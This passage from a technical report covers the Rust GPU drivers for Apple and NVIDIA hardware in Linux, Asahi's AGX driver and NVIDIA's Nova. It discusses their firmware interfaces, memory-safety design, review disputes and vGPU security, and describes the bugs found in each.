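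Moy, who heads AdaCore's source code analysis team, considers the episode a success for SPARK, arguing that the attackers had to look elsewhere because the firmware had no runtime errors to exploit. His view has some merit. Software attacks are usually much cheaper and may work from a distance, so the attackers had a strong motive to find a software bug. But this was a single exercise on one company's firmware, and Moy's account does not show how thoroughly they searched for logic errors. Zabrocki also mentioned memory exhaustion, so the attackers had noticed at least one kind of software fault that the proofs did not rule out.

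Glitching attacks are not specific to SPARK or RISC-V. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) examined attacks that disturb the supply voltage of NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip for embedded devices. Such attacks normally require physical access, so they are less of a concern for a GPU in a guarded data centre than for one in a car or a games console.

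## The Rust driver for Apple GPUs in Asahi Linux

Asahi Linux is a community project that ports Linux to Macs with Apple's own processors. Its GPU driver was the first written in Rust for the Linux kernel. Apple gave the developers no hardware documentation, so they worked out how the GPU operates by watching macOS use it.

On the original team, according to Rust for Linux's *Apple AGX GPU driver*, Asahi Lina wrote the kernel driver, Alyssa Rosenzweig wrote the OpenGL driver and shader compiler, and Ella Stanforth worked on Vulkan. Dougall Johnson and Rosenzweig deciphered the GPU's instruction set. Lina began in April 2022 with a tool that traced the traffic between macOS and the GPU, then wrote a prototype driver in Python. That August, Asahi Lina (2022) told the Rust for Linux mailing list in *Writing the Apple AGX GPU driver in Rust?* that she was leaning towards Rust because the driver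 had to manage complex data structures in memory shared with the firmware.

### A chain of pointers for every frame

Firmware on a coprocessor runs the whole GPU, and the driver controls it only through those structures. Asahi Linux's *Lina's AGX notes* describe the steps for submitting work:

1. The driver puts a message into a channel, a ring buffer in shared memory. The message contains the address of a work queue.
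2. The work queue leads to an array of addresses, one for each work item.
3. A work item describes one job, such as processing the vertices of a frame. It contains the address of a "micro sequence", a short script for the firmware to run.
4. The commands in the script contain more addresses. One leads to the structure that manages memory for vertex data, and another leads back to the work queue.

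The firmware doesn't check these addresses. If the driver has already freed one of the structures, the firmware may read whatever the kernel has since put there and crash, which forces a reboot.

The firmware also uses the GPU's page tables as its own, so the control structures for every program share one address space with the firmware. If the graphics library filled in these structures, one program could break another's rendering, so Lina had to put all of this complexity into the kernel driver.

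When Lina posted the driver for review in March 2023, she said the interface had over 70 types and more than 3,000 lines of definitions. (Her earlier figure of more than 100 structures presumably counted them differently.) The file list in *Rust DRM subsystem abstractions (& preview AGX driver)* (Asahi Lina, 2023) shows that definitions of the data the driver hands over at start-up make up more than a third of those lines. The whole driver was about 16,700 lines of Rust.

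### Tying firmware addresses to Rust lifetimes

Rust's lifetime rules apply only to references, and the compiler treats a GPU address as a plain number. Before starting on the kernel driver, Lina wrote a small test program to find out whether Rust could still track these addresses.

It could, if the driver wrapped each address in a type with a lifetime attached. The driver also splits each structure in two. One part sits in shared memory and contains the addresses that the firmware follows. The other part is an ordinary Rust value that the firmware never reads, and it owns, or holds references to, everything those addresses point to. This simplified code, which is not taken from the driver, shows the idea for a work item and its micro sequence:

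```rust
struct WorkItem {                   // kept by the driver
    steps: Shared<MicroSequence>,
}

struct RawWorkItem<'a> {            // read by the firmware
    steps: GpuPointer<'a, MicroSequence>,
}

fn draw(gpu: &Gpu) -> Shared<WorkItem> {
    let steps = gpu.new_sequence();
    let spare = gpu.new_sequence();
    gpu.new_item(WorkItem { steps }, |kept| RawWorkItem {
        steps: spare.pointer(),     // the compiler rejects this
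    })
}
```

`new_item` takes the part that the driver keeps and a small function that fills in the part for the firmware. The programmer has mistakenly used the address of `spare` in that function. Rust frees `spare` when `draw` returns, but the work item still exists after that and would contain the address of freed memory.

The `'a` in `RawWorkItem` lets the compiler catch the mistake. The declaration of `new_item` requires any address in the firmware's part to remain valid for as long as the driver's part exists. `spare` belongs to `draw` and would be freed earlier, so the compiler reports that it does not live long enough. If the programmer writes `kept.steps.pointer()` instead, the code compiles, because the work item owns `steps` and Rust can't free one without the other.

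A C compiler would accept either version. The bug might then show up only when the kernel reused the freed memory before the firmware read it, and such crashes are very hard to reproduce.

The Rust compiler can't determine when the firmware has finished with a work item. The firmware signals this by writing a new value to an agreed word in memory, and the driver has to keep the item until then. If the programmer mistakenly drops the item early, this also drops everything the item owns, and the compiler reports no error. The design leaves the programmer with fewer lifetimes to get right, because the lifetimes of the structures a work item owns follow from the lifetime of the item.

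Pointers that lead back up the chain don't fit the scheme either. A micro sequence points to its work queue, and the queue points to the item that owns the micro sequence, so neither can simply own the other. For these cases the driver has a second kind of pointer with no lifetime, and the programmer must make sure the target still exists. Type checking also can't catch an incorrect buffer size or power setting. Lina describes the result as "partial" safety for the firmware interface, which seems right.

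### Structures that change between firmware versions

Apple changes these structures between firmware releases. When Lina added support for a second firmware version to the Python prototype, she had to make over 100 changes to the definitions. The driver she posted in 2023 supported five chips, from the M1 to the M2, with two firmware versions for each.

An error in a structure's layout can be as damaging as freeing a structure that the firmware still uses. If a new firmware version adds an eight-byte field near the start of a structure, every later field moves by eight bytes, and a driver that uses the old layout will put the wrong bytes where the firmware expects an address.

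In C, Lina would have had to resort to something like compiling the whole driver several times with different settings. In Rust she wrote a macro, a piece of code that generates other code during compilation. The programmer writes each structure once and marks the fields that exist only in some versions, roughly like this:

```rust
#[versions(AGX)]
#[repr(C)]
struct QueueInfo {
    items: u64,
    #[ver(V >= V13)]
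    flags: u64,
    done: u64,
}
```

The macro turns this into a separate type for each combination of GPU generation and firmware version. `done` starts at byte 8 in the older type and byte 16 in the newer one. `repr(C)` makes the compiler keep the fields in the order written. The types are distinct, so code for one version cannot accidentally pass its structure to code for another. However, the compiler can't check that the definitions match the firmware's layout. If Lina misread a trace and put `flags` in the wrong place, the driver would compile and the firmware would misread the structure.

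### What the developers report about bugs

Asahi Lina started writing the Rust driver on 18 August 2022. It drew its first cube on 24 September and ran a complete desktop a few days later. She had expected running a desktop to expose race conditions, memory leaks and use-after-free bugs, as it usually does with a new driver this complex, but she reported having to fix only a few logic bugs and one problem in the core of the memory management code.

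She also found memory-safety bugs in her own unsafe code. In one, the abstraction for the kernel's memory allocator could free an allocator while some of its allocations still existed. She says this bug was confined to one piece of code, where a reviewer could find it, and didn't depend on how distant parts of the driver interacted.

By March 2023 the driver had been available to Asahi users for about three months. Lina had received no reports of an oops, the message Linux prints when the kernel hits a fault such as a bad memory access. She had received a couple of reports of firmware crashes and believed she had fixed the cause. The driver had also survived running out of memory, fuzzing (feeding it large numbers of malformed requests) and more than 40 days of continuous use. These results were for a simpler version of the driver. The version she posted had undergone mostly artificial tests.

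In August 2024, Lina wrote in *Linux-for-Rust or Rust-for-Linux* (asahilina, 2024) that thousands of people used the driver and that its only reported kernel oopses in production were caused by C code it shares with other drivers.

This evidence is limited because it is testimony from the driver's main author, and nobody has published a count of crashes per user for this driver or a comparable one in C. Some users don't report crashes. Part of the smooth start may also be due to Lina's unusual skill as a developer and to the Python prototype, which had settled many of the hard questions about the hardware before she wrote any Rust.

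This evidence still has some value. A driver with frequent memory errors would have produced some oopses among thousands of users over 20 months, and users did report oopses, which Lina traced to the C code. The reports are much weaker evidence about security, because ordinary use would not reveal a flaw that only an attacker would trigger, and there is no sign that outside researchers have attacked this driver the way Quarkslab attacked OpenRM. No public CVE appears to name the driver, but that is also weak evidence, because the Linux kernel project issues CVEs for its own releases and Asahi ships this driver separately.

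### The dispute over the DRM scheduler

The C code behind those oopses was the DRM scheduler, which Linux graphics drivers share. *Whither the Apple AGX graphics driver?* (Corbet, 2024) explains that the scheduler holds back each job that programs send to the GPU until everything the job depends on is done. For example, an image can't go to the screen until the GPU has drawn it. The scheduler tracks these dependencies with fences, objects that signal when a piece of work is complete.

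One of the two scheduler changes in Lina's 2023 posting let a driver postpone a job when the hardware wasn't ready. Christian König, who maintains the scheduler, rejected the change and eventually suggested using another fence instead, and Lina agreed.

They could not agree on what should happen when a driver destroys a scheduler that still has jobs. The existing code left those jobs with pointers to memory that no longer belonged to the scheduler. Lina's patch detached the jobs and freed them separately. A month later she sent a related fix for fences, which can outlive their scheduler. Each fence used a name stored in the scheduler, so any code that looked up the name after the scheduler was freed read freed memory. Her fix gave each fence its own copy of the name.

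König rejected both patches because he held that a driver must never destroy a scheduler while jobs exist. If the Apple driver did so, he considered the fault to be in that driver. A message quoted by a reader under Corbet's article describes the intended design, in which a scheduler lasts as long as its hardware and each job's fence indirectly keeps it alive. Corbet accepts that the existing drivers probably don't have this problem, and he thinks König was worried about disrupting a structure that works.

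Lina objected that a Rust abstraction can't depend on a rule of this kind. If safe code can destroy a scheduler too early and cause a use-after-free, the abstraction is unsound, even if a comment clearly warns against doing so. She could have left the C code alone and made the abstraction track every job itself, but that would have duplicated much of what the scheduler is meant to do. By her count, her patches changed fewer than 50 lines. Paolo Bonzini, another kernel developer, replied that five lines sometimes take longer to review than 500 and can have a bigger impact.

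She also disputed that the C drivers were free of the problem. The first one she checked, the panfrost driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, had the same bugs. Its users rarely notice because most drivers destroy a scheduler only when someone removes the GPU, which in practice means unplugging an external one. Lina later found another memory-safety bug in the scheduler that she said affected every driver, however it used the code. Another reader pointed out that König himself had complained on the mailing list of at least half a dozen attempts in two years to misuse fences, and had asked for ideas for enforcing the rules.

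König's rule was coherent, and a C driver that followed it was safe. But the rule was poorly documented and nothing enforced it, so Lina had the stronger argument about whether the interface was fit for a safe abstraction. The disagreement was also narrow. Lina wrote that this was the only component whose lifetime rules she couldn't express in Rust without changing the C code. She later built an abstraction for another shared component, which manages GPU address spaces, and had received no reports of regressions from it.

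Corbet thought the two sides were reviewing code against different goals, and saw no bad faith in either. But in the comments, Lina called it a mistake to give existing maintainers a veto over Rust abstractions and accused some of them of trying to sabotage the Rust project. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, replied that maintainers are short of time and have to live with the consequences of each change for years.

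After a dispute over a few dozen lines of code, Lina gave up on the C scheduler and planned a simpler replacement in Rust, at least for Rust drivers. Dave Airlie, a senior DRM maintainer, said he was not opposed to a Rust version if other drivers could use it too.

### A flaw beneath the driver

In October 2022, when the Rust driver was weeks old, Apple fixed a serious flaw that Lina had found in Apple's own GPU software. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Ventura 13* (2022) lists it as CVE-2022-32947 and says that an app could use it to run any code with kernel privileges. Positive Technologies' *PT-2022-21602 · Apple · Ipados+3* (2022) rates its severity 7.8 out of 10, lists iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches as also affected, and describes the exploit as "GPU-launched", meaning that the attack on the kernel started from the GPU.

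Apple files the flaw under "GPU Drivers" and says only that it improved memory handling, so it is unclear whether the mistake was in the macOS driver, in the firmware or in how the two set up the page tables. The same advisory lists an out-of-bounds read in the GPU drivers, CVE-2022-42833, which is the kind of bug Rust's bounds checks are designed to prevent. In an attack launched from the GPU, only the page tables limit what the program can read or write, because Rust's rules don't constrain programs running there.

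In a patch that adds Linux support for the page tables of Apple's GPUs, Asahi Lina explains that the firmware and the operating system share ownership of the part that covers kernel memory, and that the driver inserts its own entry into a table the firmware set up. Rust would not catch a wrong entry. *Lina's AGX notes* call it plausible that someone could take over the firmware completely by hijacking the page tables.

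The consequences could extend beyond graphics. In the same notes, the contributor phire, who studied an M1 Max running macOS 12.2, concluded that the coprocessor can access every page of the computer's physical memory. Phire hoped that only a small protected part of the firmware could change the page tables, but had not confirmed it.

Asahi's developers can't fix any of this from the driver because the bootloader loads Apple's firmware and write-protects it. The notes present using that firmware as non-negotiable. Even a flawless Rust driver would leave Linux users dependent on closed Apple code that has access to the same memory.

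### Still outside the mainline kernel

In March 2023, Lina hoped to get the abstractions into Linux 6.5 and the driver into 6.6, both released that year, but she missed both targets. As of September 2024, she had not posted the driver again, and Corbet wrote that she was not actively working on merging it. Lina described herself as somewhat burned out. She was waiting for other developers to merge the basic abstractions that any Rust driver needs, and complained that a few lines to wrap one common kernel structure had taken a year.

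The driver's interface to user space was another reason for delay. *Paving the Road to Vulkan on Asahi Linux* (Asahi Linux, 2023) explains that Apple can change its own version of this interface at any time because it updates the driver and the user-space software together. Linux has to keep supporting any interface it accepts, so the developers needed a design that would still work when they added Vulkan and newer GPUs.

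According to Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2025) for Linux 6.14, Rosenzweig and Janne Grunau had taken over the work and were preparing the driver for submission in March 2025. By then abstractions were entering the kernel at a healthy pace. Reviewers nearly always asked for changes, so each time an abstraction was merged, the team had to discard its own version and adapt the driver to the official one.

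In May 2025 the kernel maintainers accepted the driver's user-space interface without the driver itself. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* for Linux 6.15 says that the DRM maintainers had never done this before and calls it a one-off exception. The merge allowed Mesa, the main collection of open-source graphics libraries for Linux, to enable its support for Apple GPUs. By August the team had also merged the code that lets virtual machines use the GPU, and Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2025) for Linux 6.16 announced a "fully upstream graphics stack". That phrase covers the user-space half, since the libraries still needed a kernel driver that only Asahi's version of Linux provided.

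Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Brings Apple Silicon Improvements in the Linux 6.17 Cycle* noted that the project's lead developer had stepped away a few months earlier. Work on the driver continued, and in October 2025 Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* for Linux 6.17 announced that the GPU hardware descriptions that the driver reads at startup had been accepted into the kernel.

The driver itself was still missing from the mainline kernel in early 2026. According to a summary of a later report, *an asahi linux progress report*, it had 21,000 lines, about a quarter of the code that Asahi maintained outside the mainline kernel at version 6.18.8. In November 2026, Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) for Linux 7.3 named two major drivers that the team had submitted for review in that cycle, and neither was the GPU driver. One of them, AVD, had about 13,000 lines of changes and had spent barely three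 months in Asahi's own kernel, so size alone doesn't explain why the GPU driver has taken so long.

As far as public reports show, the driver remains outside the mainline kernel almost four years after Asahi first shipped it. The mainline kernel does include some of Lina's work, such as abstractions for GPU memory objects that other Rust drivers now use.

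## Nova, the Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs in Linux

Nova's developers have built the driver inside the mainline kernel since 2025, when they merged a stub that could do little more than identify a GPU. This avoided the long wait outside the kernel that Asahi went through. They intend Nova to replace Nouveau, the older community driver, on every NVIDIA GPU with a GSP, which means the GeForce RTX 20 series (Turing) and later. By late 2026 Nova could start these GPUs and manage their memory, but programs could not yet use it to run work on them.

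### Why the developers wanted a successor to Nouveau

Nouveau dates from about 2009. Its developers had to reverse engineer much of the hardware, and the resulting code is hard to maintain. On newer GPUs, the GSP's firmware handles most of those hardware details, and the driver only has to exchange messages with it. According to Rust for Linux, Nouveau's maintainers therefore concluded that a driver for GSP-based GPUs alone could be much simpler.

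NVIDIA can change the format of the firmware's messages from one release to the next. In *Introduce NVIDIA GPU Virtualization (vGPU) Support*, NVIDIA's Jason Gunthorpe (2024) quotes Dave Airlie of Red Hat, who called this unstable interface "100% the driving force for nova". Airlie wanted to hide the changes behind Rust macros and doubted that C macros could do this. Asahi Lina had used a Rust macro for much the same problem with Apple's firmware.

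Rust for Linux puts more weight than Airlie does on memory safety and on catching logic errors at compile time. Their accounts are compatible but suggest different tests of success. By Airlie's test, Nova succeeds if its developers can, with reasonable effort, keep up with NVIDIA's firmware, which has little to do with security.

### Growing from a stub

Kernel maintainers are reluctant to merge an abstraction that no driver uses, but a Rust driver can do almost nothing without abstractions. Krummrich (2025), in *Initial Nova Core series*, presented the stub as a way out of this "chicken and egg problem", since each new abstraction would then have a driver in the kernel to use it. In Krummrich's commit, the stub had six Rust files, and about half of its lines were in the one that identifies the GPU.

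Nova has since prompted work on Rust abstractions for PCI devices, interrupts, and direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write the computer's memory. In *Nova*, a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference in October, Krummrich and Hubbard (2026) describe this as a feedback loop in which the driver tests each abstraction as soon as it is added. Other drivers also benefit. Linux 7.2 included an abstraction for GPU address spaces that Asahi Lina had begun.

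Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova Update* (2025) gives the size of nova-core, the largest part of the driver:

| Linux version | Files | Lines of code | Lines including comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.15 (May 2025) | 6 | 286 | 387 |
| 6.16 | 7 | 572 | 788 |
| 6.17 | 21 | 2,890 | 4,246 |
| 6.18 | 29 | 3,720 | 5,710 |
| 6.19-rc1 (December 2025) | 36 | 6,872 | 10,127 |

These counts stop at the first test version of 6.19, and the driver has grown a good deal since. Krummrich's pull request for Linux 7.2 (2026) lists 17 new files in nova-core, totaling 1,896 lines, although some of that code came from older files. NVIDIA's commitment has grown as well. Ježek, in *Ovladač Nvidia Nova s novinkami pro jádro Linux 7.3*, cites a Phoronix report from a visit to NVIDIA's headquarters that many people there now work on Nova.

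### One core driver and the drivers above it

Nova consists of separate drivers, each with its own job:

- **nova-core** controls the hardware. It starts the GSP and exchanges messages with it.
- **nova-drm** offers programs the interfaces they expect from a Linux graphics driver. Graphics and compute libraries will eventually send their work through it.
- **The vGPU manager** will divide one physical GPU into virtual GPUs, or vGPUs, for virtual machines. It works with a driver for VFIO, the kernel framework that gives a virtual machine direct access to a device.

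nova-drm and the vGPU manager reach the GPU only through nova-core, so most changes in NVIDIA's firmware should affect only nova-core. A server that does nothing but host virtual machines could also run without nova-drm.

### From power-on to the first message

On the Turing, Ampere and Ada generations, nova-core starts the GPU in roughly this order:

1. It maps the GPU's control registers into the kernel's memory and reads one that identifies the model. It then waits for the GPU's built-in firmware to finish its own initialization.
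2. It loads NVIDIA's firmware files from disk into the computer's memory and picks out the signature that belongs to this model.
3. It finds FWSEC in the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card itself, and starts it on one of the GPU's Falcon controllers. FWSEC sets aside a write-protected region of GPU memory.
4. It creates the message queues in shared memory and puts two commands into them. One describes the computer to the GSP, and the other contains a list of settings.
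5. It starts Booter, another signed program, on a security controller called SEC2. Booter verifies the GSP's firmware, copies it into the protected region and starts the GSP.
6. The GSP processes the two commands. It sends back a list of register operations for the CPU to carry out, followed by a message that initialization is complete. nova-core can now send ordinary requests, such as one for the GPU's name.

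Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a dedicated controller for this, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). nova-core waits for the FSP to start securely, then sends it a message about a small signed loader for the GSP. The FSP verifies the loader and starts it, and nova-core waits until the GSP comes out of lockdown.

In both sequences, nova-core delivers the signatures, but NVIDIA's hardware and signed firmware check them. A bug in Nova could stop a GPU from starting, but it shouldn't let altered firmware pass the signature check. Writing Nova in Rust doesn't strengthen that check, whose strength depends on firmware such as the image-authentication code that NVIDIA wrote in SPARK.

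Before Linux 7.2, an administrator who detached nova-core from a GPU had to reset the GPU before attaching the driver again. The driver now notifies the GSP that it is unloading, and on the older generations it also runs Booter's unloading program and FWSEC. It cleans up in a similar way if start-up fails partway.

### Registers and device memory

A driver controls hardware by reading and writing registers, and a single register often packs several values into different bits. In C, a programmer typically extracts a value with an expression such as `(id >> 24) & 0x3f`, and a wrong number there silently yields the wrong bits. Nova's developers describe each register once instead. This is a simplified version of the one that identifies the GPU:

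```rust
register! {
    NV_PMC_BOOT_42(u32) @ 0xa00 {
        29:24 architecture ?=> Architecture;
        23:20 implementation;
    }
}

let id = bar.read(NV_PMC_BOOT_42);
let arch = id.architecture()?;
```

The macro generates a type for the register and a function for each field. On one Blackwell GPU, the register contains 0x1b2a1000. Bits 29 to 24 hold 0x1b, the number for the GPU's architecture, and bits 23 to 20 hold 2, the model within that architecture. The `?=>` converts the architecture number to one of the known architectures, or returns an error if none matches. In November 2025, before Nova supported Blackwell, nova-core read this register value, reported an unsupported chipset and did not start the GPU.

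The macro began in Nova and moved into shared kernel code with changes that Krummrich submitted in March 2026. By October the developers had made it stricter, so the compiler also rejects code that looks for a register in the wrong block of hardware. But the compiler cannot check whether 0xa00 is the right address, just as it cannot check whether Lina's definitions of Apple's structures are correct.

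The registers sit in a window of addresses called a BAR, and an access past its end could reach something else entirely. Nova gives the window's type a minimum size:

```rust
type Bar0 = pci::Bar<0x100_0000>;    // at least 16 MB

let a = bar.read32(0xa00);           // checked during compilation
let b = bar.try_read32(offset)?;     // checked at run time
```

If the GPU's window is smaller than the type requires, mapping it fails at start-up. After that, any fixed address below 16 MB is safe, and code with a larger one does not compile. When the driver calculates an address at run time, `try_read32` compares it with the window's real size and returns an error if it is too large. The compile-time check depends on the optimizer proving that the address fits. If the optimizer can't prove this, the build fails, which is annoying but much better than a stray access. In July 2026 a kernel developer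 had to fix a test that would not build with certain optimization settings, because the optimizer had left the check in place.

nova-core applies similar care to the VBIOS, which is full of offsets and lengths. For Linux 7.2, Eliot Courtney rewrote much of the code that reads it, using this pattern:

```rust
let end = start.checked_add(len).ok_or(EINVAL)?;
let image = rom.get(start..end).ok_or(EINVAL)?;
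```

If the sum overflows or the range extends past the data, the driver gives up on that one GPU instead of panicking, and the kernel keeps running.

### When the GPU disappears

A driver can lose access to a GPU while using it, either because someone unplugs an external GPU or because an administrator detaches the driver while a program has the device open. The kernel then removes the mapping for the GPU's registers, and code that kept a pointer to them would be accessing addresses that no longer belong to the GPU.

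At first Nova handled this with a check at run time:

```rust
let bar = self.bar.try_access().ok_or(ENXIO)?;
```

`try_access` returns `None` once the device is gone. If it succeeds, the kernel waits for the code using the mapping to finish before removing it. A programmer could not forget the check, but had to repeat it throughout the driver, even in code that ran only while the device was present.

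Linux 7.2 lets the compiler do most of this work, by giving the register window a lifetime:

```rust
struct Gpu<'bound> {
    bar: pci::Bar<'bound, 0x100_0000>,
}
```

`'bound` stands for the time the driver is attached to the device. The compiler rejects any code that stores `bar` somewhere it could outlast that period, such as a global variable. Krummrich changed the shared driver framework to make this possible, so drivers for other hardware can use the same technique.

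Requests from programs still need a run-time check because their timing cannot be determined at compile time. In the design Krummrich describes, code handling a request can reach the driver's data only through a guard object. When the GPU goes away, the kernel stops issuing guards, waits for code holding existing ones to finish, and then frees the data.

### Messages whose layout can change

Airlie's main concern was the firmware interface. Nova's answer so far is simpler than the macros he proposed, and looks roughly like this:

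```rust
use r570_144 as firmware;

struct GpuInfo { name: String }

impl MessageFromGsp for GpuInfo {
    type Layout = firmware::StaticInfo;

    fn read(raw: &firmware::StaticInfo) -> Result<GpuInfo> {
        // copy the name out of `raw`
    }
}
```

`r570_144` contains structure definitions that a tool generated from NVIDIA's C headers for firmware release 570.144. Only the code next to these definitions uses them, and the rest of the driver works with `GpuInfo`. If a later release moves the name field within its structure, the developers only need to regenerate the definitions. If NVIDIA renames or removes the field, `read` no longer compiles, and the error shows the developers which code to change. The compiler would not detect a field that keeps its name and type but changes its meaning.

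Before nova-core calls `read`, it checks that the message is at least as long as `Layout`. Courbot (2026), in *Warn if data remains after processing a message*, added a warning for messages longer than the driver expects, reasoning that unread data probably means a bug.

The types don't make every access to the queues safe, because the GSP can write to that memory at any time. In March 2026, Krummrich fixed undefined behaviour in code that read the queues' positions. Nova is also still untested by Airlie's standard, since supporting one firmware release is much easier than supporting several. The October agenda in *Nova GPU & DRM Rust Workshop* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026) includes the evolution of the GSP's interfaces, including a new set called the GMC APIs.

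### What works in late 2026

In December 2025, nova-core could start the GSP on Ampere and Ada GPUs. It has since gained support for Turing, Hopper and Blackwell, and for the A100, an Ampere data-centre chip that starts differently from other Ampere chips. The table includes changes that the DRM maintainers accepted in October 2026 for Linux 7.4.

| Function | State |
|---|---|
| Starting the GPU | Works from Turing to Blackwell |
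| Memory management | nova-core can allocate GPU memory, write page tables and access GPU memory from the CPU |
| Interrupts and messages that the GSP sends unprompted | In place |
| Job submission | Missing |
| Graphics through OpenGL or Vulkan | Not possible without job submission |
| CUDA | Not possible without job submission |
| Virtual GPUs | The GSP can start in vGPU mode, but mainline Linux cannot yet give a vGPU to a virtual machine |

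Nova's memory management code is recent and has probably been tested more on some GPU generations than others. Fernandes posted the tenth version of *Add memory management support* in March 2026. It worked on Ampere, and he expected it to "just work" on Blackwell once other patches were in place.

To run a job, a GPU needs a channel, a queue from which the hardware takes commands. Fernandes calls memory management critical for channels, because the commands and their data have to be somewhere the GPU can find them. The October changes add memory management code but no channels. The agenda for the October workshop still included how programs should submit jobs and the interface for compute. The developers say they want Nova to match everything OpenRM can do, and by that standard it is at an early stage.

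### Connecting nova-drm to nova-core

Until mid-2026, nova-drm could not call nova-core. The two are separate kernel modules, which the kernel can load independently, and the kernel's build system had no proper way for one Rust module to use functions from another.

Courbot wrote five patches to get round this. One difficulty was with the checksums that Linux uses to detect mismatched modules. When a module offers a function to other modules, the build system computes a checksum from the function's type, and the kernel refuses to load a module built against a different checksum. For Rust functions, the build system computed the checksums from a small C file that declared every function as a plain integer, so they would have stayed the same however much the functions changed. nova-drm could then have called a function with arguments of the wrong type, which is undefined behaviour that the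 Rust compiler would not have detected. Courbot's patches compute the checksums from the compiled Rust code instead.

Krummrich accepted four of the five patches on 29 June, and they went into Linux 7.3 with a label describing the export of Rust functions as a workaround. In July, *Export parameters from nova-core to nova-drm* (Popple, 2026) added a handle, `NovaCoreApi`, through which nova-drm makes all its requests. The version for Linux 7.4 gives this handle a lifetime, so nova-drm cannot use nova-core after nova-core has released the GPU.

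The last patch in Popple's series exposed a render node, a device file that lets programs use a GPU for drawing or computing without controlling the screen. It took one line:

```rust
const FEAT_RENDER: bool = true;
```

The line is short because an existing abstraction already contained the necessary code. A program that opens the render node can query the GPU's architecture, name and amount of memory, but it cannot send the GPU work.

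### Virtual GPUs and the argument over Rust

NVIDIA's data-centre customers often share one GPU among several virtual machines. In September 2024, NVIDIA proposed 29 patches that would have built support for this sharing on Nouveau's C code. Gunthorpe supported the plan and did not want VFIO to depend on Rust. He argued that NVIDIA would have to port the code to many old kernels, which would be difficult or impossible unless it was all in C. He suggested a very thin core driver in C, with Rust only in the graphics driver above it.

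Krummrich replied that replacing Nouveau's core was the whole point of Nova, and that the kernel would not support two drivers for the same thing in the long term. Airlie accepted a shared core but ruled out maintaining Nouveau's version of it. Gunthorpe had a fair point about old kernels, since customers get little use from a feature they can't install. But NVIDIA chose otherwise, and its vGPU developers now build on nova-core.

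KVM Forum (2025) outlines the design, which relies on SR-IOV, a hardware feature that makes one PCI device appear as several. Each vGPU is one of these "virtual functions", and a virtual machine uses it much like a card of its own. Wang (2025), in *vGPU Upstream Plan*, divided the work into three stages:

1. **Start the GSP with vGPU support on.** nova-core has to know before start-up whether the GPU will host virtual machines. Wang's patches work this out from the number of virtual functions the card offers and a setting stored in its firmware. nova-core then includes an instruction to start in vGPU mode among the settings it sends to the GSP.
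2. **Prepare vGPUs.** The GSP needs definitions of the available types before it can create any. Wang wrote a small driver through which an administrator's tools can upload them. This stage also requires interrupts, memory management and channels in nova-core.
3. **Start virtual machines.** The host switches on the virtual functions and hands them to the machines. nova-core must also be able to submit work to the GPU's copy engines, which move blocks of memory.

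Krummrich accepted the patches for the first stage on 23 July 2026, and they became part of Linux 7.3. The October changes added several things the second stage needs, but not channels.

In September, NVIDIA posted 13 patches with the vGPU manager and the VFIO driver. According to Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Adds vGPU Support to Open-Source Nova Driver*, the patches support Linux and Windows guests under QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, and will mainly serve workstation and data-centre GPUs. In November, Maldonado (2026) reported in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* that part of the code would enter Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6. A new Linux version usually comes out every nine or ten weeks, so 7.6 would probably arrive around May 2027.

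### Does a small host driver make virtualization safer?

According to Rust for Linux, a main advantage of Nova's design is that little software runs on the host, the system underneath the virtual machines. A graphics driver crash inside one virtual machine affects only that machine, whereas a crash in the host's kernel takes down all of them. The large and complicated parts, such as job submission for applications and the graphics libraries, would run in the virtual machines.

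This is sound for the host's kernel, and Rust strengthens it. An attacker in a virtual machine who gained control of the GSP might try to take over the host by sending the host's driver a false message, as Lin and colleagues did with their oversized slot count. nova-core's bounds checks would turn most such messages into errors or, at worst, a panic.

An attacker may not need to compromise the host's kernel. The GSP's firmware serves every virtual machine on the GPU and can reach all of the GPU's memory, so a flaw in it could expose one customer's data to another even if Nova has no bugs. A crash in the firmware could also stop the GPU for everyone. The firmware handles much of the virtualization too. For example, it creates the vGPUs, and Wang notes that it needs the location of each virtual function's memory window to handle that function's events. AdaCore has not named this firmware among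 the uses of SPARK, and it is probably still mostly C, since NVIDIA moved much of it to the GSP from a driver written in C.

Nova's small host driver still improves security, but only against attacks that pass through the host's driver. On these GPUs, NVIDIA's own driver also relies on the GSP's firmware, so a company that switched from it to Nova would have less C code on the host and about as much trusted firmware as before.

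The driver also may not stay small. nova-core grew from 387 lines to 10,127 in about seven months, before it had memory management or interrupts. Hosting virtual machines requires both, along with channels and some job submission. Most of that code will be Rust, which limits the damage a mistake can do. But Rust can't catch a wrong address in the GPU's page tables, and on a shared GPU that mistake could let one virtual machine access another's memory.

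## Bugs found in Nova and in the C driver it is meant to replace

Between May 2025 and April 2026, Nova's developers fixed at least 14 faults in nova-core or the shared code it relies on. Three involved undefined behaviour, all in code that handles memory shared with the GPU. In 2025, Nouveau's developers fixed a use-after-free in the C code that sends messages to the same GSP.

### Undefined behaviour in the command queue

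Nova and the GSP exchange messages through two ring buffers in shared memory, one for each direction. Each buffer is made up of 4,096-byte pages that the sender fills in order before starting over. In the buffer for messages from the GSP, `tx` marks the next page the GSP will fill and `rx` marks the next page the driver will read. The pages from `rx` up to but not including `tx` belong to the driver, and the GSP may change the others at any time.

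In Rust, memory behind a shared reference must not change, so the compiler may read a message's length from memory twice instead of keeping the first value. If the GSP changes the length between the two reads, the driver checks one value and uses another.

The function that finds the driver's pages broke this rule. In slightly simplified form:

```rust
// SAFETY: We will only access the driver-owned part of the shared memory.
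let mem = unsafe { &*self.0.as_ptr() };
let data = &mem.gspq.msgq.data;

if rx <= tx {
    (&data[rx..tx], &[])
} else {
    (&data[rx..], &data[..tx])
}
```

`as_ptr` returns the address of the whole shared area as a raw pointer, and `&*` turns that pointer into a reference. Unlike a raw pointer, a reference must not point to memory that changes. The function returns only the driver's own pages, which Courbot, who maintains Nova at NVIDIA, notes are correct and safe to use. But it briefly holds a reference to all of the shared memory, including pages that the GSP may be writing, which is undefined behaviour even if the driver never reads those pages. The matching function for outgoing commands had the same fault.

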